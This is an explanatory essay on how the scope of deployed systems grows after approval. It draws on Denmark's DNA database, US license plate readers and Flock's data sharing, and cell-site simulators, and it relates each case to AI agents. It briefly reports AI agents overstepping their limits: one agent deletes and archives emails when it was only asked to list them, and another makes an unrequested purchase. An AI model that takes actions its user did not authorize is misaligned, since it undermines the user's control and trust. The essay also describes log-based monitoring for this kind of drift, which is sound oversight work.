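# How the authorized scope of deployed autonomous systems expands after adoption

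## What it means for a system's authorized scope to expand

People usually approve an automated system for a stated purpose. A parliament passes a law, a city council votes to buy a product, or a single person types an instruction to an AI agent (an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands or sending messages). The system's authorized scope is the set of tasks, data, users and actions that the approver allowed at that moment. Systems often go beyond this scope, sometimes because a person with authority decides that they should and sometimes without any such decision.

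The use of Denmark's police DNA database expanded first in practice and then in law. Parliament set up the database in 2000 to investigate a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Nobody had mentioned burglary in six years of debate, as Bøge and Lauritsen recount in *Reassembling surveillance creep* (2017), and the law barred police from registering people charged with it. But the law also let police store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. In the autumn of 2000, police on the island of Bornholm, which had a burglary problem, began collecting the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars often left behind. A new laboratory technique could draw a profile from saliva, while the old one had needed visible blood or semen. One early match led to a burglar who eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method,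 and by 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered everything else in the database combined. In 2005 parliament changed the law so that police could register burglars by name.

### Four dimensions of scope

A system's scope has several dimensions, and it can grow on one while the others stay the same. The task is what the system is for, and in Denmark the DNA database's task moved from murder to burglary. The data is what goes into the system, which was at first the DNA of suspects in a few grave crimes and later that of most people facing a serious charge. The users are the people who may query it. In 2005, seven countries agreed a treaty in the German city of Prüm, and much of it later became EU law. Under its rules, police forces across the EU were to search one another's DNA databases and get an automatic "hit" or "no hit" within 15 minutes.

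The remaining dimension is how much the system does without a person. Engineers have graded this at least since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, a history that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) carries forward to AI agents. For agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, each with a name for the role left to the user:

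- An operator directs every action.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, or reaches a risky step that needs a yes.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

An agent's scope widens when its user goes from approving its actions to observing them, even if the task, the data and the user stay the same. Many coding agents offer an auto-approve setting that removes much of the need for approval.

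Time is a factor in all four. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists time, purpose and onward delegation among the limits that a well-scoped grant should carry. It uses the term "authority drift" for permission that ends up broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the original grant. Access that stays usable after its task has ended is a standing permission, and it exceeds what the task required even if it causes no harm for months.

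Scope is easiest to check against a written policy, which here means any recorded rule that limits use, such as a statute, a department policy, a contract term, a settings file or an explicit instruction to an agent. Practice is what people or systems did, as shown by logs, audits, court records or measurements. The Danish problem began because Parliament had serious crime in mind but passed a written policy that permitted more.

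Conventional software defines permission through access rights, which are either on or off, but an AI agent takes much of its scope from ordinary language, which is ambiguous, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They also insist that being able to take an action does not authorize an agent to take it. In their opening example, a user asks an agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few emails. The deleted emails are only promotions, and she loses nothing she needs. Zhang, Li and colleagues still conclude that the agent exceeded its scope, because whether an action was authorized does not depend on whether it did damage.

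A system can also change while its permission stays the same. Agents now retain experience, pick up new tools and revise their own workflows after deployment, so Zhaoxi Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, asks when an existing grant is still valid for an agent that has changed somewhat since the user evaluated it. Something similar happened with a much simpler technology in Denmark, where a more sensitive laboratory test extended an unchanged rule on crime-scene traces to many more crime scenes.

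### Three ways that scope widens

Scope widens by decision when someone with authority permits the system to do more, as the Danish parliament did in 2005. It widens by practice when users go beyond an unchanged written policy, as when a police officer looks up an ex-partner's car in a license plate database. It widens through the system's own actions when an AI agent does things its user did not authorize and no attacker caused them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented failures, includes a case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31.

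The first step in telling these apart is to look for a recorded decision. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) turns that into a rule that software can apply. If a user asks an agent to summarize fourth-quarter sales, reading the sales spreadsheet is in scope. If the agent later starts sharing files externally, the monitor checks the log for a new approval that covers the sharing. If there is none, the agent has drifted. The police equivalent is to look for a dated vote, amended policy or new contract and compare its date with the first use. If no decision turns up, the next step is to establish whether a person or the agent itself took the extra step.

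Real cases can be hard to classify. If Bøge and Lauritsen are right about the loophole, the Bornholm police stayed within the letter of the law. Their scheme is then not a clear case of widening by practice, because parliament had approved the means they used, though not the purpose. Anker, Doleac and Landersø give a narrower account in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, where they say that before 2005 police collected traces from lesser crimes only if they suspected a link to a serious one. If that was a binding condition, the Bornholm scheme broke it. On either account, the practice came first and the decision came years later. The 2005 law authorized the registration of burglars only from then on, so it does not affect what the police were permitted to do in 2000.

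### Function creep, as a description and as a complaint

Researchers usually call this kind of growth function creep, but they disagree about whether the term is neutral or critical.

Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, use the term "function creep" neutrally. Writing about Norway's DNA database, which had grown considerably the year before, they define it as changes in the use of a technology, especially added uses, and ask what safeguards would make it governable. Bøge and Lauritsen likewise say that creep is not necessarily negative. They also argue that technology spreads because people bring the laws, machines and interested parties into line, not by its own momentum, and that this effort can fail. Incompatible software and mismatched DNA profiles held up the Prüm network for years. Campaigners use the term more critically, as when Open Society Foundations' *Forensic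 Genetics* describes function creep as having "overcome the system" in police DNA collection, at the expense of individual rights.

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" and that none had analyzed it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. "Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, so the definition needs a baseline. "Imperceptibly transformative" means that the change looks like more of the same but is really a change in kind. People are entitled to contest it because a change of that kind happened without being noticed. Koops says an innovation may transform a system just as much, but with function creep nobody has properly acknowledged that the transformation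 calls for discussion. In his view, the term both describes and condemns, and people use it to point out a qualitative change and demand the debate that did not take place.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) applies the concept only to expansion that happens without an explicit decision. That definition would include Bornholm but exclude the 2005 law.

The researcher Arif Kornweitz raises a more basic objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, arguing that Koops and others treat creep as an exception when it is how algorithmic systems normally operate. Face recognition, for example, is built for reuse. On this view, what counts as a system's "purpose" reflects the norms of whoever had the power to define it. Kornweitz adds a case that Koops's definition would miss. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir,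 Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government because the company was known for its ties to US intelligence. The programme said Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data. The possibility of a new use had put people at risk even though the system's activity had not changed.

Kornweitz is right that somebody writes the baseline, and that it may protect some people better than others. The baseline can still be useful, because we can compare what the approver allowed with what happened without assuming that the approver was wise or that change is abnormal. This comparison works better with the neutral sense of "function creep", meaning a gradual change in what a system is used for, away from the purpose that justified it. Judging whether the change was bad then requires separate evidence.

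### What would show that a widening was wrong

The 2005 Danish law suggests that creep is not always abuse. The government proposed it in February, parliament passed it in May, and it let police register anyone charged with an offense carrying a maximum sentence of 18 months or more. The share of people facing charges who ended up in the database rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October. Anker and colleagues used that jump as a natural experiment, comparing people charged before and after the reform but leaving out the summer months, when police departments were short-staffed and still waiting for collection kits. Registration cut reoffending within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, and the effect lasted at least three years. Those registered were also more likely to find work or enroll in education. This is good evidence of a benefit, but a lower crime rate doesn't measure the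 harm registration may do to people who are charged and then cleared in court.

Denmark has continued to expand police use of DNA openly. In April 2025 the justice minister, Hummelgaard, proposed in a written presentation to parliament (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025) that police be allowed to compare crime-scene DNA with genealogy databases, arguing that they should have the tools that new methods make possible. Like the law of 2000 in its original form, the bill covers a short list of crimes. It allows such searches only for terrorism, rape, homicide and other particularly serious crimes, and only when the search is likely to be decisive (Retsinformation).

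Whether an expansion is lawful, whether it is open and whether it is beneficial are separate questions that need different evidence. A court ruling can show that an expansion was unlawful, as can a log of uses that the statute does not permit. In S. and Marper, a British case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that indefinitely keeping the DNA of people who were never convicted violated their right to private life. S was a boy whom police had arrested for attempted robbery in 2001. *Affected for good or for evil* (Amelung and Machado, 2019) calls the case the key British reference on human rights and criminal DNA databases.

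Signs that a system's scope expanded in secret include a first use before any vote or public notice, or a council learning of a capability from a newspaper. Evidence against a claimed benefit would be an evaluation with a proper comparison group that finds no effect, or a record of errors and the people they affected. A vendor's count of successful cases would not be enough to show a benefit, because it leaves out what would have happened without the system.

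### Why police technology, and what it can stand in for

AI agents that act in the world are recent, and there is little documented evidence about them. Wang and colleagues drew their incidents from two public repositories of reported failures, and they warn that the counts don't measure how often agents fail, because they cover only incidents that came to public notice. The reports also rarely document consistently what approvals an agent needed or how much access it had, and a study of scope depends on both.

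Police technology is better documented. Police departments are public bodies that answer to auditors, courts and elected councils and respond to records requests. Some of their systems have also been in use for decades, long enough to compare the original approval with what came after. Researchers could estimate the causal effect of the Danish reform because the state recorded who faced charges, when, and what became of them. The available records are biased, though, because departments that were never sued or audited and kept no logs leave little evidence of how they behaved.

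Most police technology is automated or remotely operated, not autonomous. A license plate reader photographs cars without help but does not decide what to do about them, a human pilot flies the typical police drone, and a DNA database answers queries. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous either. The police record therefore provides considerable evidence of widening by decision and by practice, but almost none of widening by the system. That evidence has to come from agents themselves. The people using the systems differ too. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervising automation concerned trained operators and machines with fixed functions, whereas agents take open-ended requests from anybody.

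### Two tests

Two tests make such different cases comparable. The first is whether the written policy constrained practice, which it did if records show that use stayed within the policy or that someone caught the breaches and stopped them. A log with no breaches is evidence of compliance, but if a department keeps no log, there is no evidence either way. Going by Bøge and Lauritsen's account, the Danish ban on registering burglars passes this test. When the Bornholm police charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared it with the stored traces, but kept the profile out of the database, as the law required. However, the law did not keep the database focused on serious crime.

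The other test is whether oversight held, meaning that some mechanism prevented, stopped or reversed a widening of scope and was not soon repealed or bypassed. It did not hold in Denmark, where the burglary work spread for more than four years and parliament then approved it, perhaps rightly. Britain did reverse course. In December 2012 a minister told Parliament that some 7,753,000 samples connected with the national DNA database had been destroyed. Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?* describes the destruction as part of implementing a new statute, the Protection of Freedoms Act.

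## License plate readers: from stolen cars to nationwide searches

An automated license plate reader photographs the plates of passing vehicles and uses software to turn each photograph into a searchable record. The technology has existed since the 1970s, and American police began to adopt it widely in the mid-2000s. Towns bought it to catch car thieves and find missing people. Police collect these records before they know what they will use them for. They have since searched the databases to support immigration enforcement, to look for a woman who had an abortion and, in many documented cases, to look for their own former partners.

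### From the alert to the archive

License plate readers work in much the same way everywhere, and the California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) describes the steps. A camera on a light pole or patrol car takes a picture, and software reads the plate number and stores it with the image, date, time and place. The software also checks the number against a hot list, a list of plates that police are looking for, such as those of stolen cars or missing persons. Officers get an alert if the number is on the list, but the system keeps the record even if it isn't. Officers can later search this archive for a full plate, part of a plate, or every vehicle that passed a certain spot at a certain time. They can also let other agencies search it.

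When the auditor examined the Los Angeles Police Department, its archive held more than 320 million images. About 400,000 of them, or 0.1%, had matched a hot list when they were taken. The rest showed cars that nobody was looking for at the time. About 13,000 people in the department had access to the images.

The archive allows new uses more readily than the alert does. An alert flags a car only after somebody has put its plate on a list. The archive holds records of every car that drove past, including from before anybody took an interest in the driver, so an officer can decide afterward what to look for. A new purpose requires only a different search, not a new camera, contract or vote. This is also why investigators value the archive. As early as 2009, the police chiefs' international association warned that cameras on patrol cars could record who had parked at addiction counseling meetings,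 doctors' offices and staging areas for protests.

Hot lists can also grow, though someone has to add the entries. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) includes the case of a driver in DeKalb County, Georgia, whom police wrongly pulled over twice after cameras flagged her new car for supposed insurance violations. The database comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their readers. In Sparks, Nevada, police received "immigration violation" alerts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), although department policy barred using the cameras for immigration enforcement.

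### What California's auditor found in 2020

Since 2016 a California law, SB 34, has required nearly every public agency with plate readers to have a written policy. The policy must state what the system is for, who may use it, how the agency will monitor it and share the data, and how long the agency will keep the data. The auditor examined four agencies in detail: the police departments of Fresno and Los Angeles and the sheriff's offices of Marin and Sacramento counties.

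None of the four agencies had a policy with everything the law required. The Los Angeles police had no plate reader policy because the lieutenant in charge thought the department's general computer policies covered the readers. The other three agencies did not fully explain who could use the system or how they would monitor those users. None of the four had audited its staff's searches, and they left some user accounts open longer than was prudent.

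Fresno and Marin had each arranged to share images with hundreds of other organizations, and Sacramento with more than a thousand. The auditor found no evidence that the three agencies had always checked whether a recipient had a right to the images and a need for them, or even that it was a public agency, the only kind of recipient the law allowed. All four agencies also kept images for much longer than they seemed to need them, from one year in Fresno to at least five in Los Angeles. At three of the four, staff typically searched for images no more than six months old.

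The auditor's statewide survey produced much better results. Of the 391 police and sheriff's departments surveyed, 230 used plate readers, and 96% of those said they had a policy. This is compatible with the detailed review of four agencies, because a department can truthfully report having a policy that leaves out half of what the law requires. The auditor thought many of the other departments probably had the same gaps. Four agencies are a small sample for judging 230, but the detailed review is still better evidence than the survey because the auditor read the policies instead of relying on what departments reported. Because nobody had audited the four agencies' searches, nobody could know whether their officers had misused the readers.

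Fresno completed its first audit of searches in June 2021, 16 months after the state auditor's review, and the state auditor marked that recommendation as fully implemented, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses*. Fresno gave the date of its audit but not the results. The state auditor had also asked the legislature to have the state's Department of Justice write a model policy that local agencies could copy. Two bills that would have required this died, and no such law had passed as of February 2022, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation Responses*.

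### A national network with local settings

Most of the California departments in that survey bought their readers from Vigilant Solutions. Flock Safety, a startup founded in 2017, has since come to dominate the market with cheap solar-powered cameras that connect to a shared network. By October 2025 it advertised more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states, as the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) noted in *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). Flock's software can also search by a car's color, make, bumper stickers or roof rack, and can identify vehicles that often travel near one another.

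Each Flock customer chooses who else may search its camera data. It can keep the data to itself, share it with particular agencies, or open it to every police user in the state, within a certain radius or nationwide. Customers turn on the nationwide option, National Lookup, by checking one box in the settings. In June 2025, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said of sharing, "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision."

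A city council may approve a few dozen cameras for its own police, and one administrator can then give thousands of outside agencies access by checking a box. The task, the cameras and the contract stay the same. The set of users is the only dimension of scope that grows, but the new users have their own purposes and operate under the laws of other states.

Flock gives each customer two monthly logs, one of searches by the customer's own staff and one of searches of the customer's cameras by outsiders. Both list who searched, when, for which plate, across how many networks and for what stated reason, but not the results.

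The reason field is the weakest part of this record. Flock requires officers to fill it in, but they can type almost anything. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. An entry made in good faith can also mislead. UWCHR at first suspected that a SeaTac officer who entered "bp" had searched on behalf of the Border Patrol. It corrected its study when the city explained that the letters stood for the Bellevue Police, but it had no way to check either interpretation.

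On May 9, 2025, a user at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched the national network and entered "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason. The search covered about 83,000 cameras, by the Institute for Justice's count, including those of Prosser and Yakima in Washington State, where abortion is a legal right. The news site 404 Media reported the search that month. The sheriff's office said it had looked for the woman out of concern for her safety, but 404 Media later found court records showing that officials had considered charging her with a crime.

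The two Washington towns had not approved that use, and the state had passed laws to protect people from investigations of this kind. But once Prosser's data were open to a Texas sheriff, the sheriff's office could search them without breaking in, and it decided what counted as a good reason to do so.

### Three routes into Washington's data

The Washington study is the closest look yet at how these settings worked in one state. In July 2025 UWCHR sent public records requests to 48 law enforcement agencies that used Flock. It asked for both kinds of log and each agency's sharing settings, to compare the outsiders an agency had approved with those who had searched. It received records from 35 jurisdictions, and its findings cover 31 agencies, which it lists.

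Some of the cities that refused records requests had apparently never used the audit tools that Flock offered as a safeguard. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila would not release their logs of outside searches, saying the logs were not public records because staff had never reviewed them. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run either report.

UWCHR described three routes by which immigration authorities could reach local data:

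- **Front door.** The local agency shares its cameras directly with the Border Patrol. At least eight agencies did so at some point in 2025: the Benton County sheriff and the police of Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima.
- **Back door.** The Border Patrol searches an agency's cameras although the agency did not explicitly authorize it. The logs of at least ten police departments showed this: Black Diamond, Centralia, Chehalis, East Wenatchee, Eatonville, Ellensburg, Grandview, Mukilteo, Prosser and Renton.
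- **Side door.** A local officer runs a search on behalf of immigration authorities. UWCHR found one case for ICE by a Washington agency. On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office made two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE".

Side-door searches were much more common than that one case suggests. Police in other states ran thousands of searches through Washington cameras, giving reasons such as "immigration" or "criminal alien". Several Washington departments also ran searches for Homeland Security Investigations, which traditionally handled trafficking and similar crimes but had moved most of its investigators to deportation work in 2025.

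The Border Patrol searched the data of at least 17 of the 22 agencies for which UWCHR had logs of outside searches. No Border Patrol searches appeared in the logs of the other five, which were the sheriff's offices of Douglas and Kittitas counties and the police departments of Lynnwood, Mount Vernon and Olympia. The logs of Kittitas County, Mount Vernon and Olympia also showed no immigration searches by other police. UWCHR suggested that these three had neither kind of search because they shared data only with agencies inside Washington State.

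That explanation is plausible for Mount Vernon and Olympia, but there is little evidence for it. Kittitas released only a month of logs, and its own settings listed organizations outside the state. The settings also did not reliably show who could search what. Renton and Prosser listed no out-of-state or federal organizations, yet the Border Patrol searched their cameras. Renton's sharing report showed 91 networks open to the department, but the logs recorded searches by its officers across as many as 6,511.

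How the Border Patrol gained back-door access remains unclear. Local police may have switched on National Lookup without understanding that it included federal agencies, as apparently happened in Syracuse, New York. Or Flock may have given the Border Patrol access to the whole network, as 404 Media concluded. If the police switched it on, they chose to widen the system's scope, though they were badly informed. If Flock opened the network, the vendor extended the scope of a public system without the authority to do so. KUOW's *Immigration enforcement agencies accessed WA law enforcement license plate data* reported that some departments said the access had surprised them, and that they had since shut off nationwide access.

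A state law, Keep Washington Working, bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement, and UWCHR considered the Yakima County searches almost certainly a violation. The legality of other searches is less clear. Some Border Patrol users gave reasons such as narcotics trafficking or money laundering, which would be ordinary criminal investigations, and many typed only "investigation" or "targeting". The logs omit results, so they don't show whether any search led to an arrest.

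### Flock's reply and its changes to federal access

Flock had already paused its federal work by the time the study came out. The company had long maintained that it had no federal contracts. In August 2025, after a Colorado television station found that federal agents had access to local data, it admitted to a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, and Homeland Security Investigations. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) recounts the pause that followed. Flock conceded that it had "communicated poorly" and had given out inaccurate information by mistake. It said it would label federal users as such and remove them from statewide and nationwide lookups, so that an agency would have to share data with them individually.

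The day after the study appeared, Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) rejected much of it. The company complained that the researchers had never asked it for information. It said that every customer has complete control over sharing, that it never shares data without the customer's knowledge or permission, and that it never enrolls agencies in automatic sharing. On abortion, it said it knew of no credible case in which anyone had used its technology to prosecute a woman for reproductive healthcare. That may well be true, but the Texas search shows that police can use the network to look for such a woman even if no prosecution follows.

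The claim about complete control is harder to accept. Ten Washington departments' logs showed searches by an agency they had not explicitly approved, and Flock did not explain how each department had given permission. According to the Institute for Justice's database, Flock also breached Boston's contract by giving outside agencies access to the city's data. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed in 2026 that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access, and the city turned off its cameras and covered them.

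Flock also introduced a filter that blocks searches for terms related to immigration or reproductive healthcare in states that forbid such searches. It stops a careless officer, or an honest one who does not know the other state's law. It does little to stop others, because a user can get around it by typing a broader word such as "investigation", as Government Technology reported. The police in Auburn, one of the eight front-door agencies, promised to review their logs every month and revoke the access of any agency that used the data for immigration enforcement. Human review is a stronger safeguard in principle, but it depends on the same reason field as the filter.

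In 2026 Flock went further and announced that local agencies would be able to limit outside searches by type, for example by allowing searches about theft but not immigration. According to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*, Langley also called on state regulators to require audits and impose harsher penalties on officers who abuse such systems. By then, the company faced other problems besides federal immigration searches.

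### Officers who looked up people they knew

California's auditor warned in 2020 that officers might use plate readers to follow former spouses and neighbors. The Institute for Justice has since collected cases of this and other abuse from news reports and public records. By December 2026, its database listed 279 incidents in four categories: stalking of partners, rivals or relatives; other use outside police work; errors, in which a camera misread a plate or an officer misread the data; and other incidents, including unauthorized sharing. The errors are a separate problem from expanded use, since many happened while police were using the cameras for their original purpose.

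Some officers have been accused of repeatedly using license plate readers to track current or former partners. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, obtained an indictment on 100 felony counts against an officer who allegedly searched for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. Police in Shively, Kentucky, arrested an officer over more than 2,000 searches for his ex, according to Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026). He could still use the system even though the woman had a protective order against him. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that prosecutors in Milwaukee accused an officer of looking up a woman he was dating and her ex-boyfriend more than 170 times in about two months. A detective assigned to investigate that officer later faced charges of misusing the readers himself.

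These officers had valid logins, and in most cases nobody had changed the rules for using them, so the scope widened by practice. Standing permissions made this easier. In Akron, Ohio, an officer kept searching while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended. A former deputy in Oakland County, Michigan, allegedly used the system after leaving the job. Shared passwords are a related weakness. An officer in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's account to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the access log listed the wrong person.

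Until recently, police departments rarely discovered on their own that officers were using plate readers to stalk people. In April 2026, the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reported that internal investigations had uncovered only a few of the dozens of cases known by then. Most came to light because a victim went to the police, usually with a broader complaint about stalking. More people outside the departments have since been reading the logs. Reporters noticed odd patterns in records from Florida, Illinois and Michigan and took them to the departments. A Massachusetts woman, who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer, discovered his searches through HaveIBeenFlocked, a website where people can check whether police have looked up their plates.

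Departments then began checking for misuse themselves, and many found it. DeKalb County, Georgia, suspended eight police employees in August 2026 after a routine audit, according to 95.5 WSB's *8 DeKalb police employees suspended over misuse of Flock Safety system* (2026). Albany, Georgia, fired five officers in July. Little Rock, Arkansas, fired an officer in May after an audit found that he searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days, and it suspended three more officers in October. What those three did is not public, and the database describes dozens of other cases only as "unspecified" misuse. In November, police in Carrollton, Texas, put an officer on paid leave during an audit that followed concerns from residents, according to Brown and Freemon's *Carrollton police officer placed on leave amid audit on Flock camera activity* (2026).

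An unusual pattern in a search log is a reason to investigate, but some investigations find no misuse. Police in McDonough, Georgia, reviewed 32 searches and concluded that all were legitimate, though the department did not explain why it had flagged them, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. ABC15's *Surprise officer cleared of misusing license plate readers* (2026) reported that an investigation in Surprise, Arizona, cleared an officer of misuse.

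The database can't show how common misuse is. San Jose's readers alone handled about 15,000 searches a day in late 2025, so a few hundred known incidents across the country could be a tiny fraction of all searches. But a false reason in the log looks much like a true one, and a department that never checks for misuse will report no cases. Jarrett (2026) pointed out in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents listed in August 2026. Officers there may misuse the data more often than officers elsewhere, but closer scrutiny could explain much of the difference, since Georgia prosecutors bring charges specifically for misusing plate reader data and the state's bureau of investigation takes such cases.

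### What police gain from the readers

Police say the readers solve crimes, and some evidence supports this. In a 2011 study with the police in Mesa, Arizona, the Police Executive Research Forum compared officers who had a reader with officers who checked plates by hand. Those with a reader got nearly three times as many hits on stolen vehicles and recovered about twice as many. In Minneapolis, police searched stored images to find a vehicle connected with a domestic kidnapping.

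The Mesa result supports using plate readers for their original purpose, since it measures alerts for stolen cars. It does not show whether keeping images for years or letting thousands of outside agencies search them is useful. The evidence for those practices consists mostly of examples like the Minneapolis kidnapping and the vendor's own research. Flock points to hit-and-runs, homicides and kidnappings in Washington, and its representatives have published an analysis that finds the system very effective. UWCHR cites other evaluations and calls the effectiveness disputed.

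Police in Columbus, Ohio, audited almost 20 million searches of the city's license plate data and found that more than 15,000, or fewer than one in a thousand, were related to immigration. According to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026), the department said it was working to restrict other agencies' access and would stop using the cameras if the city asked, but that it would then solve fewer crimes. The two sides can each cite an accurate figure from the audit, but neither figure shows how many of the other searches helped to solve a crime, which the city would need to know.

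### Contracts, laws and courts by late 2026

Many cities have decided that the benefit is not worth it, or at least not on Flock's terms. Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Ninety of them did so in August 2026, four times as many as in July, TechSpot reported. They cited cost, data sharing and misuse by officers. The company is still very large, and claimed in October 2025 to work with more than 6,000 communities.

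Los Angeles, the city with the 320 million images, became the largest city to leave Flock. The police department let its contract expire after its inspector general found that readers had wrongly flagged 161 vehicles as stolen in August and September 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen*. The complaint was about the hot list, the oldest and most accepted part of the technology.

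Austin, Texas, approved license plate readers for a one-year trial from March 2024. A council resolution set conditions, and a police unit audited use every quarter. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* found that the unit had generally reported accurate figures and ensured that officers followed the policy, though some data were late or missing. The auditor also warned that the contract with Flock needed changes to rule out unauthorized sharing. Despite the generally good compliance, Austin moved to end the program in June 2025 after public opposition. The written policy seems to have constrained the city's own officers, but the contract left open what the vendor might do with the data.

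Canceling a contract does not always remove the cameras. After Evanston, Illinois, canceled its contract in August 2025, Flock reinstalled its readers, and the city covered them. Several Washington cities turned theirs off that November in response to a ruling on public records and the UWCHR study. The two had come within weeks of each other, according to UWCHR's *Washington cities turn off Flock cameras after public records ruling* (2025).

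State rules on sharing and using plate data differ. California bars agencies from sharing it across state lines. Illinois requires outside agencies to promise in writing that they won't use its data to enforce other states' laws on abortion or immigration. A Virginia law signed in 2025 limits plate readers to certain kinds of criminal investigation. UWCHR, citing news investigations in each state, concluded that police regularly violated all three laws. The Institute for Justice's database lists more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data by out-of-state authorities. It also lists a Virginia department that shared data with the FBI without the warrant or subpoena that state law requires.

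Governments sometimes restrict the readers instead of expanding their use. When an internal review in Henrico County, Virginia, found that fire marshals had access to the readers, which state law prohibits, the county revoked their access. The legal limit worked there because someone checked the list of users against it. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott banned state agencies from spending public funds on Flock cameras on August 28, 2026. *The Texas Tribune* was about to report that one agency had quietly put at least $30 million into a surveillance network, according to EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026). The order does not affect cameras that cities and counties pay for themselves.

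Opponents of the readers have so far had little success in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but a plate on a public road is in plain view, so photographing it is not a violation in itself. Opponents argue that an archive of photographs is different because it records where a person has been. They can cite a 2018 case on cell phone location records, in which the Supreme Court held that people keep some privacy even in public and noted that such records let the government "travel back in time" to retrace someone's steps. But a federal judge ruled for the city of Norfolk when residents challenged its cameras. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed* reported that the residents planned to appeal. In San Jose, where a similar lawsuit is under way, officers have been able to search the archive without a warrant or a supervisor's approval.

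Police are also combining plate data with other data. *Flock is catching flak* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they increasingly use software for real-time crime centers, which pools large amounts of data from different sources, and that some experts find this software more worrying than the plate readers themselves. A city that approved its cameras one contract at a time may never have voted on what police can learn by combining the data.

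## Cell-site simulators: from secret use to a warrant requirement

Unlike a license plate reader, which records what anybody on the street could see, a cell-site simulator makes phones transmit information. It imitates a phone mast, so nearby phones connect to it and identify themselves, and the operator can then locate a particular phone, even inside a house. Police often call it a Stingray, after the best-known model from the Harris Corporation of Florida. For years, police in Baltimore used simulators without explaining them to the judges who signed their court orders. A Maryland appeals court, two federal departments and several states have since required warrants.

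### How police find a phone

In May 2014, Baltimore police were looking for Kerron Andrews, who was charged with attempted murder in a shooting. Judge Leahy (2016), in *State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews*, described how they found him. Detectives got his phone number from an informant and obtained a court order covering the phone. His carrier, Sprint, sent coordinates that were accurate only to within 200 to 1,600 meters. These led officers to a group of 30 to 35 apartments but didn't show which one he was in.

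Detective John Haley then used a Hailstorm, a newer Harris model. He testified that the operator enters the phone's serial number, which comes from the carrier, and the machine searches for that number among the phones that connect to it. A display like a clock face shows the direction of the signal, and a reading indicates roughly how close the phone is. The owner doesn't have to be using the phone, and the machine cannot capture it during a call because it is already connected to the real network. The Hailstorm pointed to one apartment, where a woman let the officers in. Andrews was on the couch with the phone in his pocket.

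The search also affects people whom police are not looking for. Another Baltimore detective, Emmanuel Cabreja, testified that the Hailstorm works from about a city block away and detects the identification numbers of other phones on the same carrier. Both detectives said that it does not capture the content of calls or messages. *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy* (Gillum and Linderman, 2015) pointed out that agencies had censored so many documents that outsiders could not be sure what the devices could collect.

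### What local police used it for

The military and intelligence agencies used simulators abroad before American police adopted them. A 2016 Capital News Service investigation, which collected usage logs and purchase records from across Maryland, reported that local departments learned of the devices as their use spread through federal agencies, and that federal grants often paid for them. Harford County spent more than $400,000 from a Homeland Security grant meant to prepare high-risk areas for terrorism and other threats. Jesse Bane, the sheriff who approved the purchase, said the county wanted the equipment for drug enforcement.

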